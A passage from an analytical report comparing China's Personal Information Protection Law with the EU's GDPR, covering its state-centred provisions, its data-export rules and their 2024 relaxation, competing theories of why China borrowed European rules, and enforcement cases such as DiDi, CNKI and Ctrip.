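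If the State Council wanted ride-hailing companies to keep every trip record for ten years in case the police needed it, it could issue a regulation requiring this. Article 19 would make the ten-year period lawful without any amendment to the PIPL. A European government might also order companies to keep records, but it would have to show that the order was necessary and proportionate, and a passenger could ask a court to decide whether it was.

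Similar wording appears in much of the law. Laws and administrative regulations can add legal grounds for using data (Article 13), waive the duty to notify (Article 18), and limit people's rights to know about and decide on the use of their information (Article 44). Other provisions give discretion to the CAC, which sets the conditions for moving data to another provider and can add new routes for sending it abroad. Open wording can also help the individual, as in Article 47, which allows later laws and regulations to add grounds for deletion. Article 40 allows the CAC to waive its own security assessment, a power that became important in 2024.

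According to Li and Chen, the drafters left out detail deliberately, most often where European rules fit badly with Chinese politics. They may be right, since the drafters had the detailed European text and chose not to follow it. But Chinese statutes usually state principles and leave the working rules to agencies, so a law drafted without the European model would probably have been vague too. Either way, the executive decides many of the hard questions later.

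### A protected interest and a fundamental right

The ride-hailing passenger's position also depends on the legal rank of data protection. In the EU, data protection is a fundamental right, so it binds even the institutions that make the rules. Despite the large commercial interests at stake, the EU's Court of Justice relied on this right in 2015 and 2020 to annul European Commission decisions that had allowed companies to send personal data to the United States. American intelligence agencies' access to the data was central to both cases.

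China's Civil Code, by contrast, treats personal information only as a protected interest. Chinese scholars argued fiercely over whether it should be a full civil right, and the legislature decided against it. A civil right gives its holder a fairly definite claim against others, whereas a court has more room to decide how far to protect an interest that conflicts with something else, such as a company's freedom to do business. Li and Chen therefore presume that personal information gets less protection than the recognised civil rights.

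The PIPL does use the word "right" for access, correction and deletion, but these are statutory rights, and the statute allows exceptions. Making personal information a full civil right would also have done little about government surveillance, since civil rights mainly govern relations between private parties. Binding the state would take a constitutional right. DigiChina points out that the Chinese Constitution protects the related ideas of personal dignity and confidentiality of correspondence, but Li and Chen see no working system of constitutional review through which a citizen could enforce these protections. A Chinese passenger who objected to the State Council's ten-year rule couldn't sue to have it annulled, and could at most ask the NPC Standing Committee to review it.

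Lee Bygrave, a privacy law scholar based in Norway whom Li and Chen cite, connects this to a difference between Western human rights, which exist mainly to protect individuals from state power, and China's view that rights derive from the state. The contrast is slightly oversimplified, because European governments also have extensive surveillance powers, including some for national security that the GDPR doesn't cover. However, they have to defend many of those powers in courts that can rule against them.

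### The regulator

Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that compliance with its data protection rules be "subject to control by an independent authority." Because this requirement is in the Charter, EU legislators couldn't remove it by amending the GDPR.

Besides banning data protection authorities from taking instructions, the GDPR requires each authority to choose its own staff and have a separate public budget. Its members normally serve for at least four years. Governments may appoint these members, so politics still plays some part, but the members can investigate the ministries that appointed them. The main exception to their oversight is courts acting in their judicial role.

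The PIPL has no article on the independence of regulators. Article 60 puts the CAC in charge of planning and coordination and leaves other departments to supervise their own fields. For instance, the industry ministry inspects mobile apps, and the central bank oversees data in banking. Li and Chen consider this much less centralised than the European model. But all these departments belong to the government, and the CAC is also a Party office.

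If someone complains to the CAC about a ministry's illegal use of facial recognition, Article 68 lets the CAC order a correction. However, both answer to the same leadership, and nothing in the law would stop that leadership from telling the CAC to drop the matter. Checks on the investigators are mostly internal too. Officials who want to seize a company's equipment must submit a written report to the head of their own department and get that person's approval, but the PIPL doesn't require a judge's warrant.

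A regulator close to the leadership may be very effective against companies, as China's was against DiDi. Its lack of independence matters most when the state itself is suspected of breaking the law.

### Sending data abroad

State-centric control also includes power over everyone else's data, as the rules on exporting data show. These rules are based on cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that a state has the right to govern its own digital infrastructure, data and online content. Li and Chen trace the doctrine to 2010 and say it was officially announced at China's World Internet Conference in 2014. Su and Zhang write that, under it, China treats data produced on its territory as an asset under the state's exclusive jurisdiction.

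Su and Zhang find this attitude even in the wording of a 2021 draft regulation on network data, which used the Chinese term for "outside the border" 32 times and "outside the nation" once. They read this as a claim to a single, indivisible jurisdiction. A more ordinary explanation is that Hong Kong and Macau are part of the nation but have their own legal systems, so drafters who wanted the export rules to cover data going there needed the word "border".

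Article 38 of the PIPL lets a company send personal data abroad if it "truly needs" to and meets one of these requirements:

- **Security assessment.** The CAC examines the transfer and can refuse it. Article 40 makes this compulsory for operators of critical infrastructure and for companies that handle more data than a threshold set by the CAC. Other rules require it for "important data", a category tied to national security and the public interest.
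- **Certification.** A specialised institution certifies the transfer under CAC rules. Su and Zhang compare this to the EU's binding corporate rules, the approved internal codes of multinational groups.
- **Standard contract.** The company and the foreign recipient sign a contract drafted by the CAC, and the company files it with the regulator. The filing involves no substantive review.
- **Other conditions.** Laws, administrative regulations or the CAC can add further routes.

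The certification and contract routes closely resemble European ones, but the first test under the GDPR is whether people's data will still have adequate protection after it leaves. If the European Commission has approved the destination country, companies can send data there without further permission. Otherwise they can use safeguards such as standard clauses, which need no specific authorisation from a regulator. China's 2022 rules on the security assessment also cover individuals' rights, but list them after national security and the public interest. Su (2025), summarising the joint study, describes this kind of assessment as rare in other countries' data protection laws.

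National security has also been a concern in data protection law outside China. Li and Chen mention that a Finnish data law of 1987, replaced in 1999, referred to the security of the state. They still regard China's emphasis on security as exceptional because it combines enforcement by government departments with tight control over cross-border data transfers.

The two laws also treat consent differently. Under Article 49 of the GDPR, a person's explicit consent can justify a transfer when no other safeguard is available. Article 39 of the PIPL requires "separate consent", or consent specifically to the transfer, in addition to one of the Article 38 routes. Li and Chen call this requirement controversial. It may not apply to every transfer, since Article 13 appears to waive consent when the company relies on another legal ground, such as performing a contract with the customer.

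Three further articles deal with foreign governments and organisations. Article 41 prohibits anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval. Su and Zhang cite the view that this and a similar article in the Data Security Law respond to the US CLOUD Act, which helps American investigators obtain data held abroad. The GDPR has a comparable rule in Article 48, which recognises foreign orders only if they rest on an international agreement. Articles 42 and 43 have no counterpart in the GDPR. Article 42 lets the CAC blacklist foreign organisations that violate Chinese citizens' data rights or endanger national security, and then restrict or ban transfers to them. Article 43 allows China to retaliate against countries whose data protection measures discriminate against it. China had not used Article 43 in any substantive way when Su and Zhang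 wrote in 2025, and they think it serves mainly as a signal.

### One transfer under both laws

Linden, an invented company, sells fitness watches in Hamburg and Shanghai. It has 600,000 customers in Germany and 600,000 in China, and it wants to send their names and purchase records to an analysis team in Manila.

For the German customers, Linden first checks whether the European Commission has approved the Philippines as a destination. Because it hasn't, Linden signs the Commission's standard clauses with the Manila team and makes sure that customers can still enforce their rights. Linden doesn't need permission for the transfer, and wouldn't need it even with six million customers. The German authority could suspend the transfer later if it found a problem.

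Linden has more to do before its Chinese customers' data can leave Shanghai. It must establish that it needs the transfer, assess the impact on those customers, and keep a record of the assessment for at least three years. It must also tell them who will receive their data, why, and how to exercise their rights against the recipient, and get their separate consent. The remaining requirements depend on how many customers are involved. Under the CAC's 2022 rules, transferring the data of 600,000 people would have required a full security assessment. Since March 2024, Linden can instead sign and file the standard contract or obtain certification.

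Now the Manila team asks for heart-rate readings from 20,000 users in each country. In Germany these are health data, so Linden would probably need explicit consent, but it still wouldn't need official approval for the transfer. In China they are sensitive personal information, and 20,000 people is enough to require a security assessment. The CAC could refuse the transfer on national security grounds even if every user had agreed.

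### The relaxation since 2024

Linden's lighter treatment for purchase records is part of a wider loosening of China's data export rules. Su and Zhang divide the rules' history into four phases. Before 2016, there were no specific rules. From 2016 to 2020, the Cybersecurity Law required critical infrastructure operators to store data in China, while the CAC published several broader draft rules that never took effect. Between 2021 and 2023, the PIPL and the Data Security Law extended the controls to many more companies, and the CAC wrote the detailed procedures. The controls have loosened since then.

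The main step was the CAC's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows*, which took effect on 22 March 2024. For companies outside critical infrastructure, the procedure now depends on how many people's data they have sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| Data sent abroad | People affected | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information | Fewer than 100,000 | None of the three CAC routes |
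| Ordinary personal information | 100,000 to under 1 million | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information | 1 million or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information | Fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information | 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

Some transfers are exempt because of their purpose, including many for cross-border shopping, travel and staff management. For example, sending a Chinese tourist's booking to a hotel in Rome no longer requires a contract filed in Beijing. Pilot free-trade zones can exempt more transfers by publishing "negative lists" of the data that still needs an export procedure. Data not on a zone's list can leave China without one. Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Zhejiang had issued such lists by the spring of 2025.

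Later rules have mostly added detail to this system. The State Council's *Regulations on Network Data Security Management*, in force since January 2025, repeat several of the exemptions. Because these regulations rank above the CAC's own rules, the exemptions are now harder for the CAC to withdraw. Detailed measures on certification followed in January 2026. The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect the same month, so China was making routine transfers easier while strengthening its security powers.

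The scholars whom Su and Zhang review attribute the loosening largely to its economic benefits. Strict and unpredictable rules had deterred foreign investors, and large platforms, including DiDi, had lobbied for change. Many companies had also preferred the security assessment to the lighter routes, even when the rules didn't require it, because official approval was clearer proof of compliance. Some of the literature suggests that this encouraged them to send less data abroad.

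Su and Zhang call the result "adaptive sovereignty", meaning that China still claims control over all data leaving the country but varies how strictly it exercises that control according to its economic needs and foreign pressure. Li and Chen similarly regard the 2024 changes as selective alignment that serves China's diplomacy and economic recovery. They expect the basic difference from Europe to last because the procedures still centre on the state.

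The theory fits the legal texts well but is hard to test. It treats tighter rules as asserting sovereignty and looser rules as adapting, so almost any change would seem to confirm it. Su and Zhang also studied legislation up to April 2025, from which we can't learn how often the CAC refuses a transfer. There would be stronger evidence against the theory if China gave up some of its discretion, for example by approving a foreign country's data protection in general and letting data go there without a CAC procedure. Article 12 of the PIPL encourages mutual recognition of rules and standards with other countries. The nearest step that Su and Zhang report is a 2025 work plan with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to align ASEAN's model contract clauses with China's standard contract, which would spread the Chinese procedure to more countries and leave the CAC's powers intact.

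## Why China borrowed from Europe

The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law already gave the Chinese state wide powers over where data goes, so it didn't need a European-looking privacy law to control data. The legislature could also have written privacy rules of its own design. A good explanation has to cover both why China passed a privacy law at all and why its drafters took so much of the text from the GDPR, and most theories explain only one of these well.

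### The Brussels Effect

Bradford (2020) argues in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU can regulate global markets without international institutions or the cooperation of other governments. Privacy is one example. In an interview with the *Revue Européenne du Droit*, she also mentions competition policy, environmental protection, food safety and hate speech on social media.

In the de facto Brussels Effect, companies follow EU rules outside the EU even though their own countries' laws haven't changed. A company that sells to hundreds of millions of Europeans can't easily leave the EU market, and running a separate version of its product for each legal system is expensive, so it applies the EU's rules everywhere. In the de jure Brussels Effect, foreign legislatures adopt rules like the EU's. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), the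 GDPR has had both effects.

The de facto effect can also produce the de jure one. Companies that already comply with the GDPR may want similar rules at home, because such rules make access to the European market easier. The Cato Institute's *Brussels Effect*, a review of Bradford's book, describes American technology firms that first worried about the GDPR's costs and then lobbied Congress to use the regulation.

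Li and Chen list Bradford's three reasons why a country outside Europe would adopt a law like the GDPR:

- **Data flows.** The country wants personal data to move freely between itself and the EU.
- **Existing compliance.** Its international companies already follow the GDPR.
- **Prestige.** Its lawmakers regard the GDPR as the "gold standard".

Considerable evidence supports this as a general account. By the start of 2021, 145 countries had data privacy laws, and the privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf found that the GDPR had substantially influenced most of them. But each of the three reasons depends on assumptions that may not hold for China.

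The data-flow argument holds only if a country has some chance of an "adequacy" decision, the European Commission's approval of a foreign data protection system. Li and Chen report no meaningful discussion of one for China on either side. The United States had already lost two such decisions over surveillance, and given the scale of surveillance in China, Li and Chen think it would be unrealistic to read the PIPL as a bid for EU approval.

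They also think China had little to gain. Its 2020 investment agreement with the EU was mainly about manufacturing. In 2021 the EU had a deficit of €563.6 million with the United States in information services and a surplus of €2.7 million with China. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because trade can be large in both directions and still nearly balance.

Even without any hope of approval from Brussels, China could have had a trade reason to make its law resemble the GDPR. The legal scholars Anupam Chander and Paul Schwartz counted 65 countries outside the EU whose laws allow or require a check on another country's data protection before data can go there. A Chinese company that wants customer data from those countries benefits if China's law looks familiar to them. However, these countries might object to Chinese surveillance too.

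The existing-compliance argument is weaker. Google and Facebook, which might have pressed for GDPR-style rules, had left the Chinese market, and Li and Chen point out that Chinese companies expanding into Europe are under tight state control. European regulators had also done little to make Chinese companies comply. Li and Chen's main example is TikTok, which Ireland's regulator fined €345 million in 2023, two years after China adopted the PIPL. Where Chinese companies did try to influence policy, they seem to have wanted less regulation. Tencent's research centre published several pieces arguing that the EU's strict privacy laws had hurt European businesses, and DiDi later lobbied for looser export rules.

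Prestige is harder to judge as a motive. Li and Chen call this explanation especially weak for China, since a government that insists on sovereignty in cyberspace is unlikely to admire a European law. Yet they later write that the EU model prevailed over the alternatives mainly because of its "ideational power or regulatory capacity". The two statements are compatible only if China could use the GDPR's reputation without believing in the law. It could, since Chinese officials did not need to admire the GDPR themselves to benefit from other people's admiration of it.

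Before the PIPL, Bradford doubted that European rules would have much influence in China. Her later book, *Digital Empires*, describes China as exerting influence through digital infrastructure and being less active in setting privacy standards. The PIPL therefore doesn't refute her theory, but the theory explains the PIPL only partly, and mostly through prestige.

### Gravity assist

In a gravity assist, a spacecraft flies close to a planet and uses the planet's gravity to gain speed or change course. Li and Chen use this as a metaphor for a country that moves towards a more powerful legal system, picks up momentum, and then heads somewhere else. They break the theory into three hypotheses.

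The "sources of gravity" hypothesis is that several bodies of law shape a new privacy law at once. Chinese civil, criminal, consumer and cybersecurity law all shaped the PIPL, as did the GDPR. For example, Li and Chen suspect that China divides enforcement among so many departments partly because consumer regulators already dealt with customers' data.

Li and Chen explain the borrowing as "strategic acceleration," meaning that Chinese lawmakers chose to make their law resemble the GDPR because this helped them legislate faster. The GDPR had tested wording and a good reputation, so the drafters had less to write from scratch and could defend their choices more easily.

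In the "asteroid capture" hypothesis, Li and Chen expect cyber sovereignty to capture Chinese privacy law, as a large planet can capture a passing asteroid and keep it as a moon. The resemblance to European law would then be temporary. As a precedent, they point to 2016, when observers expected a comprehensive data protection law and China enacted the Cybersecurity Law instead.

The three hypotheses are not equally easy to test. The first would be false only if the PIPL had come almost entirely from one source. Nobody believes it did, and almost every modern statute has several sources.

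The strategic acceleration hypothesis is more definite, and the drafting history gives it mixed support. The scholars' draft of the 2000s already followed a European template but stalled, so a template was not enough to produce a law. Official work began only when the legislature made the bill a priority in 2018, which could explain the speed by itself. The right to portability, one of the most European parts of the PIPL, was added in the last weeks of drafting, too late to have sped up the process much. Internal papers would strongly support the hypothesis if they showed that the drafters used the GDPR to win over reluctant ministries, and would count against it if they showed that the drafters worked mainly from Chinese texts and added European clauses at the end.

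The theory of capture by cyber sovereignty would be refuted if China moved steadily towards Europe on matters that restrain the state, for instance by creating an independent regulator or letting courts annul surveillance rules. But Li and Chen give no date for when the capture should be complete, so a defender of the theory could always argue that it is still under way. They also predict that China will enforce the PIPL in ways that produce different results from the GDPR, which is easier to check.

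The gravity-assist metaphor seems to redescribe what happened rather than explain it. An engineer who knows a planet's mass and a spacecraft's path can calculate the change in speed beforehand. The legal version has no equivalent of mass or distance, so nobody could have used it in 2018 to predict which articles China would copy. The images are also inconsistent, because a crew or control room chooses a spacecraft's route, while an asteroid drifts until something catches it. Li and Chen describe Chinese lawmakers as deliberate strategists in the first part of the story but give them much less to do at the end. Cyber sovereignty was also official doctrine by 2014, so it was already influencing Chinese law well before the supposed acceleration towards Europe.

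Li and Chen observe that where the PIPL matches the GDPR, it doesn't conflict with the state's interest in national security. The rules on consent, joint handlers and impact assessments mostly burden companies. The PIPL has no independent regulator, which would have burdened the state. The drafters also made European rules vaguer where they might have interfered with the state's interests. This pattern is fairly useful for predicting what China will borrow.

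The rule does little to explain why China wanted a privacy law at all. Li and Chen suggest that adopting a respected foreign model may defuse demands at home for better protection, but they don't develop the idea.

### Privacy law as a source of legitimacy

In *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024), Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, asks why governments that repress their citizens also protect their privacy. China is far from alone in doing both. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, rates only about half of the roughly 130 countries with data privacy laws as free. Public demand is central to Jia's explanation.

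Jia's argument starts with how quickly Chinese life moved online, which exposed people to fraud, leaks and intrusive apps and made many of them angry. A government without competitive elections needs other ways to persuade people that it deserves to rule, and one is to respond visibly to complaints. The leadership therefore passed privacy laws and presented itself as the public's protector against criminals, greedy companies and careless local officials. It never counted the central party-state among the offenders. He concludes that China's leaders adopted privacy law to maintain their surveillance state, because people who see the central government as their protector may mind its own intrusions less.

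The public anger is well documented. In a 2006 media survey, about 92% of respondents worried that others could too easily disclose and misuse their private information, and 74% wanted stricter laws. In 2016 a fraudster used the personal details of Xu Yuyu, an 18-year-old from a poor family in Shandong, to cheat her out of her college tuition money, and she died of a heart attack when she found out. The head of the university she was about to enter publicly called for a personal information law. In 2019, users of the face-swapping app Zao discovered that its terms gave the company permanent rights over their images, and they flooded Apple's app store with complaints until the company backed down.

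Some scandals involved the state. Officials in Zhengzhou gave red health codes to 1,317 people to stop them travelling to a protest over frozen bank deposits. The codes were supposed to track exposure to Covid-19. This case fits Jia's argument well, because the officials were local and the authorities punished them.

China's leaders were aware of the anger. In a notice on the 2021 holidays, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council listed violations of citizens' personal information among the risks to social stability. In his 2022 report to the Party Congress, Xi Jinping mentioned protecting personal information once, next to workplace, food and drug safety. He didn't mention it in the sections on digital development, trade and foreign policy.

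Jia finds the same message in state media. In 2018 Robin Li, co-founder of the search company Baidu, said that Chinese people were more willing than others to trade privacy for convenience. The state broadcaster CCTV argued in a rebuttal the next day that companies forced users to give up their privacy, and it endorsed calls for stronger rules. After the PIPL passed, the legislature's website carried an article titled "Shining a Sword Through Legislation", which described the law's protections as care for the people.

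Chinese courts, prosecutors and police also publish "model cases", which advertise their work and guide later decisions. The national prosecutors' office chose eleven privacy cases for its first collection. In one, prosecutors in Jiangxi found that a county agricultural bureau had put the bank account and identity numbers of more than a thousand farmers online, and got the bureau to take the numbers down. Jia notes that when state bodies get into trouble over privacy, it is commonly for accidental publication like this rather than surveillance.

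He searched the national court database himself and found a case in which a Shandong court refused a woman's request that a pharmacy delete her data, because local pandemic rules didn't authorise the deletion. The official collections rarely include cases like this, in which state interests defeat a privacy claim.

Enforcement campaigns, in which agencies concentrate on one kind of offence for a few months, send a similar signal. When prosecutors, the Supreme People's Court and the police ministry called for tougher action on data crimes in 2013, they cited strong public reactions and the need to protect social harmony. In 2019 the police made data theft a target of a national "Clean Network" campaign.

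Much of this evidence shows how China's leaders want people to see the privacy laws. It is weaker evidence of why they passed them, because governments describe all sorts of laws as care for the people. A decision that limited the state's own power is more convincing. In 2019 the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission objected to rules in Gansu and Inner Mongolia that let traffic police search drivers' phone records after an accident. It found that the rules violated the constitutional freedom and privacy of correspondence, and both regions removed them. The searches had annoyed many drivers and had almost nothing to do with trade or national security.

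### Growth, influence and security

Jia accepts that economic growth, global influence and national security all played a part in China's privacy laws. He argues that even together they leave too much unexplained.

Chinese e-commerce grew from under 1% of the world market at the start of the 2010s to over 40%, and overtook America's in 2013, before China had most of its privacy rules. This weakens the growth argument, that a country that wants a digital economy needs a privacy law because people buy more online when they trust companies with their data. Zhang Xinbao, who led the scholars' draft of 2019, said that the PIPL's largest impact on companies was its high cost of compliance. Regulators also cited privacy during the crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020, which is hard to see as a growth policy because it cut about US$1 trillion from the sector's value. The legislature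 had published the first draft of the PIPL before Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant, gave the speech that set off the crackdown, so the law wasn't simply a tool for it.

Although this shows that China didn't need a privacy law for its e-commerce boom, growth could still have mattered to the people who wrote the rules. *China's Emerging Data Privacy System and GDPR*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the drafters of the 2018 Personal Information Security Specification relied heavily on the GDPR but claimed to have made their standard more permissive and "business friendly", largely to avoid holding back fields such as AI. Economic aims probably affected how much of the GDPR China was willing to adopt, though they may not explain why it has a privacy law.

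The influence argument is that a country with a recognisable privacy law can attract foreign data and has a better chance of shaping the next set of international rules. Jia replies that scholars were drafting a Chinese privacy law in the early 2000s, before the leadership saw data as a strategic resource. This reply only partly succeeds, because the early draft never became law and doesn't explain why one passed in 2021, when Chinese leaders plainly did see data this way. Jia's stronger objection is that foreign ambitions can't account for domestic campaigns against data thieves.

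National security explains the PIPL's controls on exporting data and its blacklist for foreign organisations. It can also overlap with privacy, as with DiDi, whose records could presumably have revealed where senior officials travelled. But most of the offences that Chinese authorities pursue, such as stealing pensioners' details to sell them fake health products, have almost nothing to do with national security.

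There is little direct evidence for the most ambitious part of Jia's theory, that privacy law makes people more tolerant of government surveillance. In a 2019 survey of 6,600 internet users in four countries, 60% of Chinese respondents trusted their central government's use of facial recognition, compared with 35% of Americans. Only 17% of Chinese respondents accepted its use by private companies, compared with 30% of Americans. Jia would expect this pattern, with the state as protector and companies as the threat. However, the survey came two years before the PIPL, so the law can't have caused these attitudes, and people in China may be reluctant to criticise the government to a pollster.

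Jia's theory also explains the demand for a privacy law much better than the choice of the GDPR as a model, the part Li and Chen explain best. Angry citizens wanted protection from fraud and from apps that collected too much data, and China could have provided that with a tougher, American-style consumer law.

### A third way, or two pillars

*China's Approach on Data Privacy Law* (Pernot-Leplay, 2020) calls China's system a "third way" between the United States and the EU, because China treats privacy from companies and privacy from the state as separate matters. A shopper gets growing protection against an online shop, but not the same protection against the police. Pernot-Leplay also suggests a motive for this system and, in a passage that Jia cites, describes the main challenge as securing the flow of data that the digital economy needs without the state losing control.

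Li and Chen consider this account dated because it came out before the PIPL, though Lee later applied its label to the PIPL's first draft. The PIPL brought China closer to Europe by covering companies and state organs in one law, but its rules for state organs are separate and looser, so Pernot-Leplay's central distinction still holds. By 2023, Pernot-Leplay was writing with W. Gregory Voss, a law professor in France, about how China had intertwined data privacy with national security, according to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by W. Gregory Voss and Emmanuel Pernot-Leplay*.

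The legal scholar Rogier Creemers divides the Chinese system into two pillars, one protecting personal information and the other data security. He regards the second as a considerable innovation. The division helps explain why the PIPL looks so European. China put many of its distinctive national security rules into a separate law, which left the privacy law freer to follow the GDPR. The separation isn't complete, since the PIPL's rules on exporting data also address national security.

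Creemers also sees the PIPL's rules on state organs as an attempt to balance disciplining government departments with leaving the police and security services free to carry out surveillance. This is close to Jia's view that the centre uses privacy law to control local officials without constraining itself.

### Influence in the other direction

The Beijing Effect refers to China's influence on other countries. *The Beijing Effect* (Erie and Streinz, 2021) argues that Chinese technology companies, by building and running developing countries' networks, shape how those countries govern data. It draws on official documents and four years of fieldwork in one country that hosts Chinese digital projects. In Guarini Global's summary of the article, *China's Influence in Global Data Governance Explained*, Erie and Streinz agree with Bradford that China can't reproduce the Brussels Effect, which depends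 on global companies choosing to apply European law outside Europe.

Suppose a government with hardly any data law hires a Chinese company to build its data centres. The company's technical choices help determine where data is stored and how it moves before the local parliament has debated either question. The government may believe it has gained "data sovereignty", or control over its own data. Erie and Streinz call this sovereignty illusory because the Chinese party-state keeps some control over the companies that supply the equipment.

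Chinese companies' supply of networks gave China another way to gain influence abroad, which weakens the idea that it needed a GDPR-like law to do so. The two methods could also work together, since a familiar-looking statute could make China's rules easier to accept. None of this explains why China took rules from Europe.

### Shared motives and different predictions

All of these accounts allow for economic growth as a motive, and most allow for state security. They also agree that Chinese lawmakers chose what to take from the GDPR according to their own needs, or at least none depends on lawmakers having shared its commitment to fundamental rights. Li and Chen, like Jia, give legitimacy a large role, but Li and Chen argue that the GDPR's reputation helped justify the new law, whereas Jia argues that the new law helped justify the Party's rule.

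Their arguments lead to different expectations about what China would do next in some situations.

| Event | Brussels Effect | Gravity assist | Jia's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU weakens the GDPR | China has less reason to keep similar rules | Little change, since China has already used the GDPR's momentum | Little change unless the Chinese public loses interest in privacy |
| A company's data scandal angers the public but doesn't affect security | No particular response | A weak or selective response | A quick and well-publicised response |
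| People complain about surveillance by the central government | No particular response | Security comes first | Censors contain the complaint |

The experience of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, resembles the last two rows of the table. When her residential compound in Beijing planned to require face scans at the entrance, she objected that this broke privacy rules, and the neighbourhood committee made the scans optional. She also opposed facial recognition in the Beijing subway and wrote that abuse by public authorities worried her more than misuse by companies. In September 2022, shortly before the Party Congress, the government censored her on social media. She had criticised other policies too, so her views on surveillance may not have been the reason.

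The first row may soon be testable. *China Is Building an Alternative to the Brussels Effect on Data* (Decarolis, 2026) describes how the EU is trying to simplify its rules while Beijing promotes a state-centred alternative. If China relaxed the same duties soon after the EU did, the Brussels Effect would look stronger than Li and Chen allow. Changes to consent or individual rights would be the most informative, because China has been loosening its data export rules since 2024 for its own economic reasons.

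## How the Chinese privacy law works in practice

Companies can't ignore the provisions that China borrowed, so these are more than a façade, although Li and Chen describe the Brussels Effect in China as at best "a phenomenon on paper". Local authorities have to obey the PIPL too, though mostly when a higher authority wants them to. There is hardly any sign that the law restrains the central party-state.

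### DiDi and the fines that followed

The DiDi fine of July 2022 is still by far the largest known penalty under China's data laws. According to Jia, a CAC official said the violations involved almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, 107 million pieces of passengers' facial recognition data and 1.4 million pieces of information about family relationships.

Even so, the case is a poor guide to how the PIPL normally works. The CAC opened it as a cybersecurity review, days after DiDi listed in New York, and never explained how it became mainly a privacy case. The CAC based the fine on all three data laws, so we can't tell how much of it was for breaking the PIPL. Probably most of it was, because at the time only the PIPL allowed fines set as a percentage of revenue.

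But DiDi had done much of this before the PIPL took effect, and Jia points out that the law could not technically apply retroactively. The regulator applied it to that conduct anyway. In 2023, however, Beijing's high court refused to apply the law retroactively when a citizen complained that a residents' committee had misused personal information.

Other companies besides DiDi have received major fines, although Li and Chen wrote in 2024 that DiDi's was the only one. In September 2023 the CAC fined CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) for collecting unnecessary personal information, or collecting it without consent, through 14 apps. That is the PIPL's maximum for a fine not based on revenue. In June 2026 the CAC's Shanghai office fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan. Li and Chen were still right to treat DiDi's fine as exceptional,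 since it was about 800 times larger than Ctrip's.

The law's design partly explains why large fines are rare. According to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026), regulators respond to an ordinary violation by warning the company, ordering it to correct the problem and confiscating any illegal gains. They can fine it up to 1 million yuan if it refuses, so a company that complies after the first warning will usually pay no fine. The far higher ceiling that CNKI's fine reached applies only when the circumstances are "serious".

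### App inspections

Most companies encounter the law through inspections of their apps. After the 2019 scandal over the face-swapping app Zao, the industry ministry, MIIT, ordered the company behind it to inspect itself and make changes. The ministry claimed to have tested more than 80,000 apps over the following year and ordered fixes for privacy violations in 8,000 of them. In research that Jia cites, the legal scholar Angela Zhang found that MIIT targeted four times as many apps in 2021 as in 2020. Its inspectors pay particular attention to software development kits (SDKs), ready-made components that developers build into their apps and that may send users' data to another company.

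Several agencies now publish lists of offending apps. The August issue of Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025), a law firm's monthly digest, reported that the police ministry had named 33 apps, a national computer virus centre had named 68, and Shanghai's telecoms regulator had named 162 apps and mini-programs. Regulators also name state-owned companies. A Shanghai list from that November, summarised in JD Supra's *China Monthly Data Protection Update* (2025), included apps from the state-owned airline China Eastern and the British manufacturer Dyson.

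The CAC, MIIT and the police ministry also ran joint national campaigns in 2025 and 2026. Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026) reports that in the second campaign, from April to August, officials told the operators of more than 4,000 apps and SDKs to make corrections, publicly named over 1,100 of them, and penalised more than 400. Some were ordered removed from app stores, which can hurt a company that depends on its app more than a fine would.

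Many of the faults concern duties that the PIPL shares with the GDPR. *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (Luo, 2026) lists missing privacy policies, inaccurate notices, forced consent to unnecessary data collection, and apps that give users no way to delete their accounts. At least these provisions of the PIPL have some effect in practice.

The official figures measure activity, though, and provide little evidence of whether users are better off. In Xinhua's *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026), a student surnamed Li describes getting sales calls immediately after signing up to an educational platform to download exam notes. He still doesn't know who got his information or whether anyone can fully delete it, although the PIPL gives him rights to information and deletion.

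### Penalties for data exports

For years China's data export rules were "long on rules but short on consequences", in the words of DLA Piper's *China's data regulator means business* (2026). That has begun to change, at least in Shanghai. In May 2025 the city's CAC office penalised the local affiliate of a luxury brand that had sent customers' data to its global headquarters. The company had used none of the required procedures, hadn't obtained separate consent, and hadn't encrypted the data or removed identifying details.

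Ctrip's 2026 fine was the highest so far for a data export violation, according to China Briefing. Luo writes that Ctrip had CAC approval but didn't fully comply with it, while China Briefing says the company may have skipped the security assessment, submitted it incorrectly or used a procedure meant for smaller transfers. The regulator said only that Ctrip had failed to implement the assessment requirements and had exported data illegally, so other companies can learn little from its statement.

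Two other Shanghai cases are more informative. In the first, a hotel management company applied for a security assessment to send booking data abroad. The CAC approved the transfer in general but rejected some data fields as unnecessary. The company sent those fields anyway, and the Shanghai office fined it. This is rare public evidence that the CAC refuses exports, at least in part. In the second case, a property manager sent people's accommodation and financial account details abroad without using any of the procedures, and received only a warning.

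Luo infers that regulators may regard defying a refusal as worse than never asking for permission. If so, the penalties depend more on disrespect for the regulator than on harm to individuals, since financial details are presumably more sensitive than a few extra booking fields. Two cases are too few to be sure, and the property manager may simply have been more cooperative. Shanghai may also be unusual. DLA Piper expects that CAC offices elsewhere have acted too, but those offices don't publish their cases in the same way.

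Penalties for poor security are usually small. In April 2026, officials in Zhejiang used the Data Security Law to fine a technology company 50,000 yuan (about US$7,360) after hackers got past a weak password and stole data from its server. A count of PIPL cases would not include this fine.

### Facial recognition and compliance audits

China has supplemented the PIPL's general rules with detailed rules on facial recognition. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court told courts to support residents who ask for another way into their building when its managers require face scans. Since June 2025, rules from the CAC and the police ministry have barred organisations from making a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work.

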